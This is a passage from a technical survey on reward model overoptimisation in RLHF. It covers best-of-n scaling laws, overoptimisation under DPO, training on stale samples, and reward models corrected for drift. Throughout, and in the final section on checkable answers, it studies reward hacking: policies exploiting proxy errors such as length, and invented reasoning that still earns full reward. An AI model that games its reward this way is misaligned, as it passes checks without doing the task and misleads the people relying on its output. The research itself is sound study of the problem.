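Tracking true quality during training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

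One way to optimise needs no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence from the original model has a standard formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

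The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method: $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it starts to fall. This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength that the symbol stood for earlier. The table uses invented values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for best-of-n.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
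| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and generating more answers after that makes the chosen one worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held for $n$ up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was a sponge, at 0.23. Among 1,000, it was a tornado, at 0.90, but its gold reward was much lower than the sponge's. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the curves only measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model.

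Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would keep rising by a fixed fraction of every gain in proxy reward. That fraction would be half if the noise varied as much as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will reward length well past the point where it helps.

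Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n only picks among answers the original model gives, while reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, partly in ways unrelated to reward. KL is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods. The two looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

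### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the original model but did not measurably change the gold reward at a given distance, so it worked like early stopping. It also increased the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

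For images, a penalty also made little difference in *Explicit Critic Guidance* when models were compared at the same reward, but it preserved most of the image quality in *Flow-GRPO*. The kind of reward may again be part of the reason.

### How far more comparisons help

Larger proxies overoptimised less, and so did proxies with more training data, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use and $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the gain in true reward in their theoretical model is at most

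$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, only more comparisons can raise this limit, and they raise it slowly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line explained 57%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these data barely distinguish the two logarithmic curves. The slow growth is consistent with Ban and colleagues' image reward model, which was still exploitable after 5 million votes. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from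 a fixed model, rather than training it. They also located each peak with the gold reward, which a developer would not have.

### DPO: learning without new samples

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips both the separate reward model and the generation of new text. It uses the same implied reward as GDRO and CRD, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the loss by putting this reward into the usual preference model, where the constant cancels. For a stored pair with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

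$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point. With $\beta=0.1$, fine-tuning must multiply the model's odds of writing the first answer rather than the second by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to match this preference. A small $\beta$ therefore allows fine-tuning to change the model a lot.

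Lai and colleagues also cover preference optimisation for diffusion models, where these probabilities have to be approximated.

DPO doesn't query a reward model during training, so the trained model can't exploit a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. The original paper left open whether overoptimisation would appear anyway. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset rose and then fell. Runs with weak KL penalties often peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model's performance declined almost at once, while the largest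 model's showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy on the comparisons predicted the win rate, so developers would have to judge new summaries to find out when to stop training.

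Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which many different models can minimise. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the original model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new model does too. The new model can give each of them 50%, or give each 5% and put the other 90% on C, which nobody judged. In small experiments with a single stored preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC moved probability from both answers in the pair to unseen answers. GDRO had a similar problem when its best stored image became less probable.

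*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) measured the benefit of training on fresh samples. Online DPO samples new answers from the current model, ranks them with a reward, and applies the DPO loss. It performed about as well as GRPO, and both clearly beat DPO trained on stored data. A version that updated the generating model less often performed nearly as well as the fully online one.

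The image evidence is more favourable to fixed data, since GDRO, trained on a stored pool of images, produced better pictures than *Flow-GRPO* at the same task reward. But GDRO had 16 scored images per prompt, which provide much more information than one preferred and one rejected answer.

### Stale samples and reused samples

Generating text and training on it run best on different software, and in ordinary online training one has to wait for the other. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate GPUs, so the model always learns from answers that an earlier version generated. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how old those answers can be.

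They generated $N$ batches at a time and made one update on each, so the model had changed $N-1$ times by the time it trained on the last batch. On Reddit summaries, PPO's win rate according to a gold reward model fell as $N$ went from 1 to 64, although 1 and 2 gave similar results. But all the runs lay on about the same curve of win rate against KL, so stale samples slowed progress along the curve without lowering the win rate at a given KL.

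Zhang and colleagues' image experiments did not isolate the effect of staleness. Their DDPO version with 100 updates per epoch overoptimised more than the version with 2, but its updates were also noisier and staler. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the number and size of updates fixed and changed only the staleness. When they instead made two or three updates on the same batch, the two smaller models reached a higher win rate for the same number of generated answers, but all the models had a higher KL at a given win rate. If image models behave the same way, the extra updates probably contributed more to the overoptimisation than the staleness did. The comparison is loose, because the image study measured held-out reward at equal training reward, not win rate at equal KL.

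Online DPO tolerated stale samples best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Larger language models tolerated staleness better than small ones. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more tolerant of staleness.

Training a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on answers only one update old took 38% less time than ordinary training. Both versions of the chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. GPT-4o judged those comparisons and had also supplied the labels for the reward model, so this test could miss flaws that GPT-4o overlooks. On grade-school maths problems, training took 129 minutes instead of 218, and accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary training.

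Newer work, mostly on maths and code, goes further in training on stale samples. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, reports about the same accuracy as synchronous training at asynchrony ratios of 2 and 8, where higher ratios allow staler samples. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) took samples from a fixed copy of the model for ten iterations at a time and found no overall drop in maths performance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO with fewer samples by reusing old ones.

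There are limits to this. The importance weight of a whole answer is a product over its tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more probable, the answer's weight would be about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few such answers come to dominate the updates, and that a falling effective sample size predicts the trouble. This is the number of fresh samples that the weighted ones are worth, usually calculated as

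$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the bakery signs, with weights of 6, 2.4 and one seventh, 100 images from the reference model are about as useful as 31 from the midway model. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this effective sample size drops, and choose a baseline that minimises the variance. Their training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

Asynchrony also solves a problem that image generators rarely have. Images usually take a fixed number of denoising steps. In language models, one answer can be far longer than the rest and delay the whole batch, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. GRPO makes the wait worse, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because it cannot calculate an advantage until the whole group has finished. *Periodic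 Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training without using stale samples, so some of the speedup is possible without the trade-off.

### Correcting the reward model for drift

Importance weights can also go into the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere will fit them best on the kind of text it learned from. As the language model changes, a different fit would serve it better. Their method pauses every 100,000 samples and retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each pair the weight

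$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The method gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to generate, which requires no new labels. It also resets the KL penalty's reference to the current model at each pause.

In the main test on summaries, a model with 1 billion parameters won 73.6% of comparisons under a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for PPO and 43.7% for DPO. A separate ablation, run with a single random seed, shows where the gain comes from.

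| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the full gain. The corrected reward model probably adds something, but the weights are very unlikely to be the reason. Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance, so a weight of a million becomes 1.014. The ablation does not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter.

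Moving the reference is the closer parallel with work on image models, where GARDO does much the same. Tuning the strength of PPO's fixed penalty did not work as well as the full method. This agrees with the result on resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*.

### Answers that a program can check

In maths and programming, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests. This reward is much closer to what people want than a learned score is, and a model cannot earn it by making a wrong answer sound confident. The counting and spelling rules for images are similar, but correct lettering is a small part of a good photograph, whereas a correct answer is often most of a solution's value.

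Overoptimisation is still possible. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a valid proof. The benefits can also be narrow. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on checkable tasks did little for performance on other tasks and sometimes reduced it, though training on the two kinds in turn helped considerably.

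Most of the recent evidence that old samples are safe to reuse comes from these tasks, and the tests count correct answers. It is weaker evidence that reuse is safe with learned rewards. In the summarisation experiments, which used learned rewards, repeated updates on the same samples moved the model further from its starting point.
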